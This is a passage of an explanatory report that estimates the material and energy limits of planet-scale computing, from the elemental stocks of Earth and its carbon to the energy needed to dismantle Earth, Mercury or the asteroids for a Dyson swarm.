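The 30 K swarm would weigh seven times as much as all the planets together but compute only ten times as fast as the 300 K swarm. Each kilogram of surface supports eight times as many erasures per second at 600 K as at 300 K. A computer limited by matter should therefore run hot, even though each erasure would then use more energy.

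There is even less reason to run today's chips cold, because they use far more energy than the Landauer limit. By Turyshev's formula, raising the radiators from 350 to 400 K would cut their weight by about 40%, if other heat sources were negligible. But *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* warns that hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner.

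Reversible computing also saves energy by using more matter, since it spreads the work over more processors and runs each one more slowly. Suppose a reversible computer has a total mass *M* and plenty of sunlight. It uses *N* kilograms for processors and the rest for collectors and radiators, which weigh *s* kilograms per watt. Its power is then (*M* − *N*)/*s*, and by the √(*PN/c*) law it performs

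√(*N*(*M* − *N*)/(*sc*))

operations per second. This is greatest when *N* = *M*/2, so the best design puts half its matter into processors and half into powering and cooling them. In the thin panels designed for today's chips, processors make up only 7% of the weight. A swarm that had already captured all the Sun's light could gain more computation by adding reversible processors, until their upkeep used half its power.

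## Which chemical elements does computing hardware need, and how much of each does Earth hold?

Earth has enough mass for a computer that captures all of the Sun's light. But the computer would need elements that conduct, insulate and switch, and some of those are rare.

### What today's hardware is made of

A chip is a slice of silicon with transistors on its surface and layers of fine wiring above them. Traces of other elements, called dopants, control how well each part of the silicon conducts electricity. A wafer lightly doped with boron has about one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms.

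*The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland, 2017) combines published estimates of elemental abundances in Earth's mantle and core. Multiplying the combined abundances by Earth's mass gives the amounts in the table.

| Element | Main uses in computing hardware | Earth's total stock |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | insulating layers of silicon dioxide | 1.8 × 10²⁴ kg |
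| Silicon | chips and solar cells | 9.6 × 10²³ kg |
| Aluminium | heat sinks, wiring in older chips | 9.2 × 10²² kg |
| Cobalt | linings and contacts for the finest wires | 5.0 × 10²¹ kg |
| Copper | wiring, circuit boards, cooling plates | 4.1 × 10²⁰ kg |
| Germanium | optical fibre, some fast transistors, solar cells for satellites | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ kg |
| Gallium | lasers, power supplies, radio chips | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ kg |
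| Hafnium | the thin insulator that separates a transistor's gate from its channel | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kg |
| Tungsten | contacts between transistors and wiring | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ kg |
| Boron | dopant (as are phosphorus and arsenic, which are more common) | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ kg |
| Tantalum | capacitors, barriers that keep copper from leaking into the chip | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ kg |

The figure for copper could be off by more than a quarter, and the one for germanium by a third.

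Most of the metal in a computer is outside the chips. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) finds that the processor and memory cause most of the carbon emissions from making a graphics card, while the circuit board and heat sink account for nearly all the depletion of metals. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that few figures exist for the materials in AI data centres, so it uses estimates for ordinary servers. It also lists tin and gold among the metals in AI's supply chain, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds lithium and the rare earths.

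### Materials for denser machines

Sandberg's diamond-like design, Zeus, would consist mostly of carbon. The strong bonds in diamond would let parts only a few atoms across keep their shape.

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain would use many materials because each shell would have a different temperature. His post *Reversible computing & MBrains* lists titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, silicon, organic molecules and high-temperature superconductors. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as its material could get without melting.

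Superconductors need some relatively rare elements. Today's superconducting circuits mostly use niobium, of which Earth has about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. The best-known high-temperature superconductor, YBCO, contains yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen.

Structures and radiators have much less strict material requirements. Most could be made of iron, magnesium or aluminium, which are all plentiful. Radiators can make up most of a machine's weight, so common metals could supply most of the material.

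### What Earth is made of

Iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium make up 93.0 ± 1.5% of the planet, according to Wang and colleagues. Nickel, calcium, aluminium and sulphur bring the total to 98.6%.

The table gives percentages by mass. For crust values with no single uncertainty available, it gives the range of published estimates. The last column uses typical values for dry plant matter, because plants contain about 80% of the carbon in living things.

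| | Whole planet | Continental crust | Ocean and air | Living things (dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.1 × 10²² kg | 1.4 × 10²¹ kg | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg |
| Iron | 31.2 ± 1.0 | 3.8–7.1 | trace | 0.01 |
| Oxygen | 30.8 ± 0.7 | about 46 | 86 | 45 |
| Silicon | 16.0 ± 0.8 | 27–30 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Magnesium | 15.1 ± 0.2 | 1.7–3.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Aluminium | 1.54 ± 0.09 | 8.0–8.5 | trace | trace |
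| Carbon | 0.26 ± 0.22 | 0.02–0.4 | 0.003 | 45 |
| Hydrogen | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.14 | 11 | 6 |

Geologists know the abundances of common elements in the upper crust more precisely than these ranges suggest. In 2025, Rudnick, Han and colleagues estimated that the upper crust is 63.55 ± 0.62% silicon dioxide, or 29.7 ± 0.3% silicon. For rarer elements, WebElements' *Abundance in Earth's crust (by weight)* describes its figures as probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

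Carbon is the least certain of the major hardware elements. Its uncertainty in the table is almost as large as the estimate itself.

### How much carbon is in the core?

Molten iron absorbs carbon readily, so when Earth's iron sank to form the core, it took carbon down with it. The mantle and crust now contain only 140 ± 40 parts per million of carbon, according to an estimate cited in *Carbon Depletion in the Early Solar System* (2023). That is about 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms. The core could hold from twice to over a hundred times as much.

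*Core-mantle partitioning and the bulk Earth abundances of hydrogen and carbon* (Tsutsumi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses models of Earth's formation to estimate that the core is 0.19 to 1.37% carbon, compared with 0.1 to 0.2% in an earlier study. To measure how carbon divides between rock and metal, the team squeezed samples between diamonds to 330,000 to 560,000 times atmospheric pressure and melted them at up to 4,760 K. They found that hydrogen in the iron reduces the amount of carbon it absorbs, and that carbon likewise reduces the amount of hydrogen. Earlier researchers had missed this because they measured the two elements separately.

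Researchers can also use earthquakes to estimate how much carbon the core holds. *Carbon-depleted outer core revealed by sound velocity measurements of liquid iron–carbon alloy* compares the speed of sound in molten iron containing carbon with the speed of seismic waves through the outer core. A carbon content of at most 1.2% would match the seismic speed, but carbon alone would have to make up 2.9 to 3.8% of the core to explain its low density, so other light elements must account for much of the low density.

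*Constraining Earth's core composition from inner core nucleation* (Wilson, Davies and colleagues, 2025) argues that the core contains more carbon. A liquid has to cool below its melting point before it starts to freeze, and the paper uses simulations to estimate how far below it the core would have had to cool to form the solid inner core. Pure iron would need far more cooling than geophysical evidence allows, but carbon reduces the cooling needed. The core would need to cool about 480 degrees below its melting point with 2.4% carbon by mass and, by extrapolation, 266 degrees with 3.8%.

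| Evidence | Carbon in the core | Carbon in the whole Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier formation models | 0.1–0.2% | 2.2–4.4 × 10²¹ kg |
| Tsutsumi and colleagues | 0.19–1.37% | 4.2 × 10²¹ to 2.6 × 10²² kg |
| Speed of sound | at most 1.2% | at most 2.4 × 10²² kg |
| Wilson and colleagues | 2.4–3.8% | 4.7–7.4 × 10²² kg |

The argument from freezing is the weakest of these. The most generous limit on the cooling is 420 degrees, but a stricter reading of the evidence allows less than 100, and the core would need more than that to freeze even if it were 3.8% carbon. Wilson and colleagues simulated only iron and carbon, whereas the real core contains several light elements. The range from Tsutsumi and colleagues better fits the core's density and the speed of sound through it, so the calculations below use that range.

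### How much hardware could Earth supply?

Earth holds between 4.2 × 10²¹ and 2.6 × 10²² kilograms of carbon, at most about a third of the Moon's mass. Zeus, a planet-sized computer, would weigh 1.8 times as much as Earth, so building it from diamond would take all the carbon from 400 to 2,600 Earths. The outer layer, which computes and stores data, would weigh only about 4.8 × 10²¹ kilograms, so Earth might have enough carbon for that layer but not for the interior.

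For silicon chips, the answer depends on the minor ingredients. A chip might be 1% copper by mass, which would form a layer 2 micrometres thick on an ordinary wafer, and contain 100 parts per million of tantalum and 5 of hafnium. These shares are rough estimates based on layer thicknesses and could be several times too high or too low.

| Hardware | First element to run out | Most hardware Earth could supply |
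|---|---|---|
| YBCO superconductor | barium | 6 × 10¹⁹ kg |
| Silicon chips with copper wires and tantalum barriers | tantalum | 1.8 × 10²¹ kg |
| Diamond | carbon | 4.2 × 10²¹ to 2.6 × 10²² kg |
| Silicon carbide | carbon | 1.4–8.8 × 10²² kg |
| Silicon chips with copper wires but no tantalum | copper | 4 × 10²² kg |
| Silicon chips with aluminium wires, silicon dioxide insulators and no rare metals | silicon | about 10²⁴ kg |

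Builders making today's chips would run out of tantalum after using less than 0.2% of Earth's silicon. Making chips without tantalum would raise the limit on their number more than 20-fold, and replacing copper and the rarer metals as well would raise it another 24-fold.

Even the tantalum limit would allow a very large computer made of today's chips. Nvidia's B200 has 3 grams of bare silicon per kilowatt. At that ratio, a Dyson swarm that used a fifth of the Sun's output for computing would need 2.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of chips, which would contain an eighth of Earth's tantalum. A computer that used a fifth of the sunlight reaching Earth would need about 10,000 tonnes of tantalum, a few years of mining at today's rate.

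Scarce elements matter more for machines that need a lot of hardware, such as reversible computers and those that mostly store data. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brain memories*, expected such machines to accumulate memories as they aged and to keep adding storage. Such a machine could eventually use up an element that its processors alone would need very little of.

### Carbon within reach

The core begins 2,900 kilometres below the surface, while the deepest borehole reached about 12 kilometres. A builder who left the planet intact would have to rely on the carbon in the crust, oceans, air and living things.

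| Where the carbon is | Amount | Compared with human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Earth | 4.2 × 10²¹ to 2.6 × 10²² kg | 70 to 440 billion times |
| Continental crust | about 4 × 10¹⁹ kg | 700 million times |
| Oceans | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kg | 630,000 times |
| Air | 6 × 10¹⁴ kg | 10,000 times |
| Living things | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg | 9,000 times |
| Human bodies | 6 × 10¹⁰ kg | 1 |

The crust figure uses a 1995 estimate of 0.2% carbon from the *GERM Reservoir Database*, though other estimates range from a tenth of that to twice that. Most of this carbon is in limestone and other sedimentary rocks. The ocean figure comes from the Deep Carbon Observatory, an international research programme that published an inventory of Earth's carbon in 2019. According to *Deep Carbon Observatory quantifies carbon emissions* in Lab News, the deep ocean holds 85% of the carbon above the solid surface.

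The observatory estimated Earth's total at 1.85 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than half of Tsutsumi and colleagues' lowest figure. BBC News' *Scientists estimate Earth's total carbon store* reports that two thirds of it is in the core, but Eos describes the estimates for the core and lower mantle as speculative. (Both Lab News and BBC News put the share above the surface at 0.2%, but the observatory's own totals give 0.002%.)

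*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, a figure that could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.7. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes, bacteria for about 70 billion, livestock for 100 million and people for 60 million. Carbon makes up about 18% of a human body (Leahy, 2019, National Geographic).

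Volcanoes release more carbon each year than all human bodies contain. *Scientists quantify global volcanic CO2 venting; estimate total carbon on Earth* (2019) estimates that they emit 280 to 360 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which contain 76 to 98 million tonnes of carbon.

### How much energy does extraction take?

Separating an element from a mixture lowers the mixture's entropy, so it takes work, just as erasing a bit does. If the element makes up a fraction *x* of the atoms, and the atoms neither attract nor repel one another, the minimum work is

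*RT* ln(1/*x*) per mole,

where *R* is the gas constant, 8.3 joules per mole per kelvin, and a mole is 6 × 10²³ atoms. At room temperature, an element present at one part per million needs at least 34 kilojoules per mole. For each atom, this is the same as erasing 20 bits at the Landauer limit.

The work needed to separate an element rises only slowly with its rarity. An element at one part per billion needs 50% more work per mole than one at one part per million. In most rocks, breaking the bonds between atoms takes far more energy than sorting them. The table gives the energy in megajoules per kilogram.

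| Element | Minimum to sort it from average crust | Minimum to split its oxide | Typical use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.14 | 30 | about 45 for crude silicon, several hundred for chips |
| Aluminium | 0.25 | 29 | about 50 in electricity for smelting alone |
| Copper | 0.42 | 2 | about 50 |

Aluminium smelters use no more than twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires. Copper producers use over a hundred times the minimum energy needed to separate the metal from the rock, even though they start with ore about a hundred times richer than average rock. Much of that energy goes into digging, crushing and grinding the waste rock that comes with the copper. Removing one part per million of impurities from silicon takes about a joule per kilogram in theory, but factories use hundreds of megajoules per kilogram to purify silicon for chips.

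A large computer could spare the energy to extract rare elements from ordinary rock. If tantalum made up 100 parts per million of the silicon in a B200, the silicon would contain 0.3 milligrams of it, about as much as 150 grams of average crust. Breaking that rock down completely into its elements would take at least 2 megajoules, which the chip uses in under 40 minutes. Even a process that needed a hundred times that minimum would use less energy than the chip does in three days.

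Extracting the common elements would take a lot of energy only because a planetary machine would need so much of them. Separating all of Earth's silicon from oxygen would take about 3 × 10³¹ joules. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in 5 million years, and the Sun emits it in less than a day. A machine limited to Earth's sunlight would therefore run short of power long before it ran out of silicon.

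Depth also makes some elements harder to reach. According to Wang and colleagues, the core holds about three quarters of Earth's copper and nine tenths of its cobalt and germanium. Almost all the hafnium and over 90% of the tantalum are in the mantle and crust, closer to the surface but still mostly too deep to mine.

### Why gallium and germanium are scarce today

Copper is only about three times as common as gallium in Earth's crust (about 60 parts per million compared with 19), but the world mines about 25,000 times as much copper. World gallium output in 2025 was about 900 tonnes, 99% of it from China, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

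Gallium is spread thinly through other minerals and rarely forms its own ores, so producers recover it as a by-product, mainly when they turn bauxite into aluminium. Schnebele puts the average gallium content of bauxite at 50 parts per million. The roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year would therefore contain over 20,000 tonnes of gallium, and producers recover about 4% of it. World bauxite resources contain more than a million tonnes of gallium, enough for over 1,000 years at the current rate of production. Producers could also increase output quickly, because existing plants can make 1,700 tonnes a year, almost twice what they made in 2025.

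Germanium is a by-product of zinc ores and some coal. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that the metal's price in Europe rose from $3,150 per kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October. China exported almost 37 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. World production figures are poor because most producers don't publish their output.

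Government policy caused these shortages, not a lack of atoms. China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, according to Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*. During the ban, buyers paid about 30% more per kilogram of gallium metal, but US imports of it from all countries more than doubled, and US consumption rose slightly, from 18.7 to 19 tonnes.

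The USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* lists China as the largest producer of 39 of the 77 minerals the agency tracked in 2023. China also mines almost 83% of the world's tungsten, according to the USGS. These shares depend on where companies have built mines and refineries, and other countries could build their own within years or decades. Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea have new gallium projects.

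### Could one element decide the limit?

Running out of an element stops a machine only if nothing else can do the same job. Engineers already replace several scarce elements in some uses. Silicon competes with gallium arsenide in solar cells, and silicon-germanium is replacing gallium arsenide in some transistors. Silicon or gallium arsenide can replace germanium in some electronics. Schnebele finds no effective substitutes for gallium chips in many military applications. No other material performs as well there, but this doesn't mean that computing requires gallium.

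Substitutes usually perform worse. Aluminium wires, for example, have about 60% more resistance than copper wires of the same size. In a reversible computer whose heat came entirely from its wiring, each operation would produce 60% more heat at the same speed. By the √(*PN/c*) law, that would cut total computation by about 20% if the power and amount of hardware stayed the same. But switching to aluminium and giving up the other scarce metals would also let Earth supply 24 times as much hardware. With all of it running on the same power, the machine would compute almost four times as fast as one that had stopped growing when its copper ran out, if upkeep were negligible.

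Because carbon is scarcer than silicon, Earth could supply 37 to 230 times as much silicon hardware as diamond hardware. To match the silicon machine with the same power, a diamond machine would have to produce 37 to 230 times less heat per kilogram when running at the same speed. Diamond hardware might achieve that, since atomically precise parts could be much smaller than today's transistors, but nobody has built any to compare.

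A builder could use carbon where it helped most and silicon elsewhere, so running out of carbon would slow the machine's growth without stopping it. An extra kilogram of carbon would still be more useful than an extra kilogram of silicon if it did more computing. How much more useful would depend on the best available substitute for carbon.

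## What would it cost to take apart Earth, Mercury or the asteroids?

Most of Earth's silicon, copper and carbon lies too deep for any mine to reach. Extracting all of it would require dismantling the planet from the outside in, lifting each layer against the gravity of everything below. Mercury and the asteroids have much weaker gravity, so collecting their matter takes far less energy.

### Gravitational binding energy

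A body's gravitational binding energy is the least energy needed to pull all its matter apart against its own gravity. To calculate it for a ball of uniform density ρ, we can imagine peeling off thin shells from the outside in and carrying each one far enough away that the ball's pull on it is negligible.

When the ball has shrunk to radius *r*, its mass is (4/3)π*r*³ρ, and the next shell, of thickness d*r*, has a mass of 4π*r*²ρ d*r*. Removing a kilogram takes *G* times the ball's mass divided by *r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. The shell therefore takes

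(16/3)π²*G*ρ²*r*⁴ d*r*.

Adding up the shells from the surface to the centre gives (16/15)π²*G*ρ²*R*⁵ for a ball of radius *R*. In terms of the total mass *M*, this is

3*GM*²/5*R*.

The uniform-density formula gives 2.24 × 10³² joules for Earth. Earth's dense core concentrates mass near the centre, which makes the planet harder to pull apart. Using densities inferred from earthquakes raises the energy by 11%, to 2.49 × 10³² joules. The table uses the uniform-density formula for every body and assumes that all the power goes into lifting. The asteroid in the table has a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre and orbits as far from the Sun as Ceres, the largest asteroid.

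| Body | Mass | Binding energy | Energy per kilogram | Time on the sunlight it intercepts | Time on the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.2 × 10³² J | 37.5 MJ | 41 million years | 6.8 days |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 5.4 MJ | 330,000 years | 78 minutes |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 1.7 MJ | 300,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Ceres | 9.4 × 10²⁰ kg | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 0.08 MJ | 19,000 years | 0.2 seconds |
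| Asteroid 100 km across | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ kg | 1.4 × 10²¹ J | 0.001 MJ | 31 years | 4 microseconds |

The asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, and Ceres makes up 39% of it. Pulling every asteroid apart would take roughly 10²⁶ joules, about 1/18,000 of the energy needed for Mercury.

Small bodies take little energy per kilogram to dismantle because, at a given density, that energy grows with the square of the radius. A launcher on the 100-kilometre asteroid would only have to throw rock at 210 kilometres per hour for it to escape. The outermost material takes the most energy per kilogram to remove. A kilogram from Earth's surface takes 62.5 megajoules, five thirds of the average for the whole planet.

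Earth and Mercury intercept almost the same amount of sunlight, because Mercury is smaller but much closer to the Sun. Mercury's binding energy is 125 times smaller, so it would be faster to dismantle, but doing so with only the sunlight it intercepts would still take 330,000 years. The Sun's full output would do the job in just over an hour, but the builder would first have to make a swarm of collectors to capture it.

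### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

The way out is to build collectors from the first material and use their power to lift more. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that machines could take Mercury apart this way in 31 years and 85 days. They wanted a Dyson swarm to launch probes to other galaxies, so their design has mirrors and power converters but no computers. They assume that machines can do all the work, including building more factories, and that:

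1. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the light that the collectors capture reaches Mercury as usable energy.
3. A tenth of this energy lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.
4. Turning material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
5. Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

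Lifting a kilogram from Mercury's surface takes 9 megajoules, and the plan uses ten times that, 90 megajoules, on each kilogram. Half of the kilogram becomes collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That half kilogram sends about 390 watts back to Mercury, enough to supply the 90 megajoules in less than three days.

The five-year delay therefore affects the pace much more than the energy does. Power stays the same for the first five years, then rises in steps as each generation of collectors starts working. The steps gradually merge into smooth growth, with power doubling about every eight months. Most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years.

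Armstrong and Sandberg say the details make little difference as long as the feedback loop works. A simplified version of their model supports this. Starting with a tenth of the panels adds only about two years, and spending ten times as much energy on each kilogram lengthens the project to about 50 years. Cutting the delay from five years to one shortens the project to about nine years. Armstrong says in *The far future of intelligent life* that the 31-year schedule is unrealistic because people who attempted the project would finish within 15 years.

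Bradbury (1999) defended a far shorter estimate of 11 days in *SPACE*, a mailing-list message, using microscopic machines that would copy themselves very quickly. *The industrial explosion* gives a reason to expect small machines to be faster: they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material more quickly, as bacteria do. But with Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, even machines that built instantly could double their power only about once every day or two. Growing from one square kilometre of panels to the power the plan needs takes over 47 doublings, so 11 days would require much thinner collectors. Bradbury listed the collectors' thickness and the time needed to move them to the far side of the Sun among the limits on speed.

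A builder could also gain time by covering Mercury with solar panels before launching anything, an option thequantummilkman raises in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Mercury intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 26 times the 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts given there. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would take almost two decades to supply that much, so factories that spread across the surface faster could save years.

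### How heat slows the work

By the end of the plan, the collectors would send roughly 6 × 10²³ watts to Mercury. If nine tenths of this became heat, a surface of Mercury's original size would have to reach about 19,000 K to radiate it, over three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core but do not calculate the surface temperature.

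No solid launcher could survive this heat. As thequantummilkman notes, even tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest known melting points, melts at around 4,000 K. Refrigerating the launchers would not help, because the hot side of the refrigerator would melt.

The heat sets a maximum rate at which any body can lose mass. Suppose each joule spent on lifting leaves *h* joules of heat at the surface. At temperature *T*, the surface radiates 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴ watts, and lifting one kilogram from it takes (4/3)π*G*ρ*R*² joules. The most the builder can remove per second is therefore

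4π*R*²σ*T*⁴ ÷ (*h* × (4/3)π*G*ρ*R*²) = 3σ*T*⁴/(*hG*ρ) kilograms.

A larger body has more surface to radiate heat from, but each kilogram takes proportionally more energy to lift, so the radius cancels out. A builder can therefore remove as many kilograms per second from an asteroid as from a planet of the same density, and can go faster by mining many small bodies at once.

If a tenth of the energy used for lifting became heat, Earth at 1,000 K could lose 4.6 trillion kilograms per second, and removing all of it would take 41,000 years. Dividing the total heat by the power Earth's present surface could radiate gives only 25,000 years, because that calculation ignores how the surface shrinks as the planet loses mass.

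| Surface temperature | Mercury, 9 J of heat per joule of lifting | Mercury, 1 J of heat | Mercury, 0.1 J of heat | Earth, 0.1 J of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 200,000 years | 22,000 years | 2,200 years | 41,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 12,500 years | 1,400 years | 140 years | 2,600 years |
| 4,000 K | 780 years | 87 years | 9 years | 160 years |

The column with 9 joules of heat assumes the worst case for Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget, in which all the energy not used for lifting becomes heat on Mercury. A builder could avoid most of this heat by launching raw rock and refining it in space, where there is plenty of room for radiators. Only losses in the launchers and power receivers would then heat the planet. But most of the mass leaves in the last four years of the 31-year plan, so keeping to that schedule at 1,000 K would require those losses to be less than a five-thousandth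 of the lifting energy. Unless the builder finds another way to remove the heat, the plan would probably take centuries or millennia instead of decades.

### Ways around the heat limit

The planet could not absorb the heat for long. At the rate of heat flow through rock that thequantummilkman gives, heat would spread only about 25 metres in a decade. Even if the heat could spread evenly, the Sun's full output would melt all of Mercury in less than half an hour. Earth's interior already holds roughly 10³¹ joules of heat, about half as much as the launchers would add if they wasted a tenth of the lifting energy.

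Launching rock while it is hot would remove a larger share of the launchers' waste heat on Mercury than on Earth. Rock launched at 1,000 K would carry away about 0.7 megajoules of heat per kilogram. Launchers with 10% losses would leave behind 0.9 megajoules for each kilogram launched from Mercury's surface, so the hot rock would offset most of that heat. On Earth, the losses would be 6.3 megajoules per kilogram, and the rock would offset only a ninth.

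The builder could also make radiators from material already removed from the planet. Dismantling Earth in 100 years, with the same 10% losses, would take radiators at 1,000 K with about 410 times Earth's surface area. At 5 kilograms per square metre, they would weigh about 10¹⁸ kilograms, less than a five-millionth of Earth's mass. The harder problem would be moving heat from the ground to radiators far above it and holding up the pipes. Bradbury suggested enlarging the surface with very tall diamond-like towers, and thequantummilkman considers rings that circle the planet and support platforms.

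A more unusual proposal in the same post would keep some of the heat off Mercury. A launcher would throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy satellite passing close to the surface would catch it and absorb the heat of the collision. A collision at escape speed would release about 9 megajoules per kilogram of rock, enough to melt the rock several times over, so the satellite would have to be far heavier than the rock it catches. Each catch would also slow the satellite, so it would need another push.

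In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson suggested using an electrical machine to spin a planet faster and faster until material flew off the equator. Apart from the machine's losses and friction inside the planet, the energy would go into motion instead of heat. Sunlight would be a poor way to spin the planet. thequantummilkman calculated that the pressure of all the Sun's light on one side of Mercury would take 11 years to bring the equator to escape speed. In that time the light would carry about 74,000 times Mercury's binding energy, so absorbing even a tiny fraction of it would vaporize the planet.

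In principle, a builder could also vaporize Mercury, but mirrors would not do it well. They can't make a surface hotter than the Sun's surface, which is about 5,800 K. Iron atoms at that temperature move at about 1.5 kilometres per second on average, but they need 4.3 kilometres per second to escape Mercury. The builder would instead have to convert the sunlight into electricity, send it as laser or microwave beams, and catch the escaping vapour. Bradbury proposed letting the vapour condense at various distances from the planet but thought launching selected material would waste less energy.

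### Keeping the collectors from colliding

A finished swarm would also need constant steering. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) calculates that in a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, satellites on random orbits would each hit another after about two months on average. But fragments from each crash would destroy more satellites, and this chain reaction could grind down the swarm in about two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a full swarm left to itself on random orbits would "immediately self-destruct".

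Armstrong and Sandberg expect well-chosen orbits and small course corrections to prevent collisions. Lacki's result is consistent with this, because it concerns what happens when guidance fails. But steering would have to be part of the swarm's upkeep, and a failure that lasted only months could destroy a structure that took decades to build. A sparser swarm that blocked 1% of the Sun's light would have about 100 times as long before its satellites began to collide.

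### How soon would the material repay its energy?

Suppose a builder turns a kilogram of Earth into part of a computer orbiting the Sun at Earth's distance, with a specific mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range. The kilogram then supports 25 watts of computing power. At that rate, it would repay its lifting energy in

37.5 × 10⁶ J ÷ 25 W = 1.5 million seconds,

or about 17 days. A kilogram from the surface would take 29 days. Even if only a tenth of the energy went into lifting, the average kilogram would repay the total in less than six months.

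Lifting the material for a kilogram of hardware would take two and a half days of that hardware's power from Mercury, 19 hours from the Moon and under an hour from Ceres. For these bodies, refining would take much more energy than lifting. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes 23 days of the same power, and purifying a kilogram of silicon for chips takes several months. Weak gravity therefore saves less energy overall than the binding energies suggest.

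Earth's gravity alone would not deter a builder who planned to use the hardware for years, but this holds only while there is unused sunlight to collect. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, half of Earth's mass would be enough for a complete swarm. More material would add no power, though a reversible computer could use it to compute more with the same power.

### Would the crust be enough?

A builder could remove just the outer part of a planet. Earth's crust weighs about 2.7 × 10²² kilograms, or 0.45% of the planet. Lifting it would take 1.7 × 10³⁰ joules, almost as much as taking apart all of Mercury, which would provide 12 times as much matter. The sunlight reaching Earth would take about 310,000 years to supply the energy for lifting the crust. If 10% of the energy used were lost as heat and radiated away at 1,000 K, the work would take at least 185 years.

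At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the crust would still provide enough material for a computer that uses almost 1% of the Sun's output, or about 20 million times the sunlight reaching Earth.

With lighter collectors, it would be unnecessary to dismantle Mercury either. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre comes from spreading half of Mercury over the whole sphere, and corresponds to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect the real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Without the struts, a complete sphere of iron film that thin would weigh 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass and 14% of the asteroid belt's. Sandberg now favours foil collectors that would need only the largest asteroids. But a swarm that also used the power for computing would need processors and radiators, which weigh much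 more than the film.

### Which bodies would a builder use first?

The first machines would come from Earth's surface, because the mines and factories are already there. The Moon is the obvious next source, since lifting a kilogram from its surface takes 1/22 as much energy as lifting it from Earth's. SpaceX told investors in August 2026 that it planned to build satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). The company is also competing for NASA's $10 billion in lunar base contracts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*).

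Universe Today quotes Musk as proposing an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon that would send out 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year and "harness a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 1,000 terawatts of satellites would weigh 40 billion tonnes, and launching them over a year would take an average of 3.6 terawatts, about a fifth of humanity's energy use. At a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take almost 4 billion years, so the factories would have to multiply for the plan to succeed within a reasonable time.

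Lunar factories may be unable to copy themselves from lunar material alone. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar industry that recycles its chemicals and gets most of what it needs from common rock, but needs some material from asteroids to complete the cycle. It would run on nuclear fission, which works through the two-week lunar night.

Asteroids need the least energy to take apart, and a builder could mine thousands at once without overheating any of them. But sunlight at Ceres is only about 13% as strong as at Earth. Sending material from there towards Earth's orbit requires a velocity change of about 5 kilometres per second, or 12 megajoules per kilogram, more than launching it from Mercury. Solar sails could move it with less energy from the builder, but more slowly. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the whole asteroid belt has only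 enough matter to use 0.08% of the Sun's output.

Mercury would therefore be the next large source, with enough matter to use 11% of the Sun's output. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) prefers Mars as a production site because its surface is less harsh, its atmosphere helps spacecraft land, and its materials allow more designs. These are good reasons to start a small project on Mars, but Mercury is the better planet to take apart completely, because Mars takes 40% more energy per kilogram and intercepts only an eighth as much sunlight.

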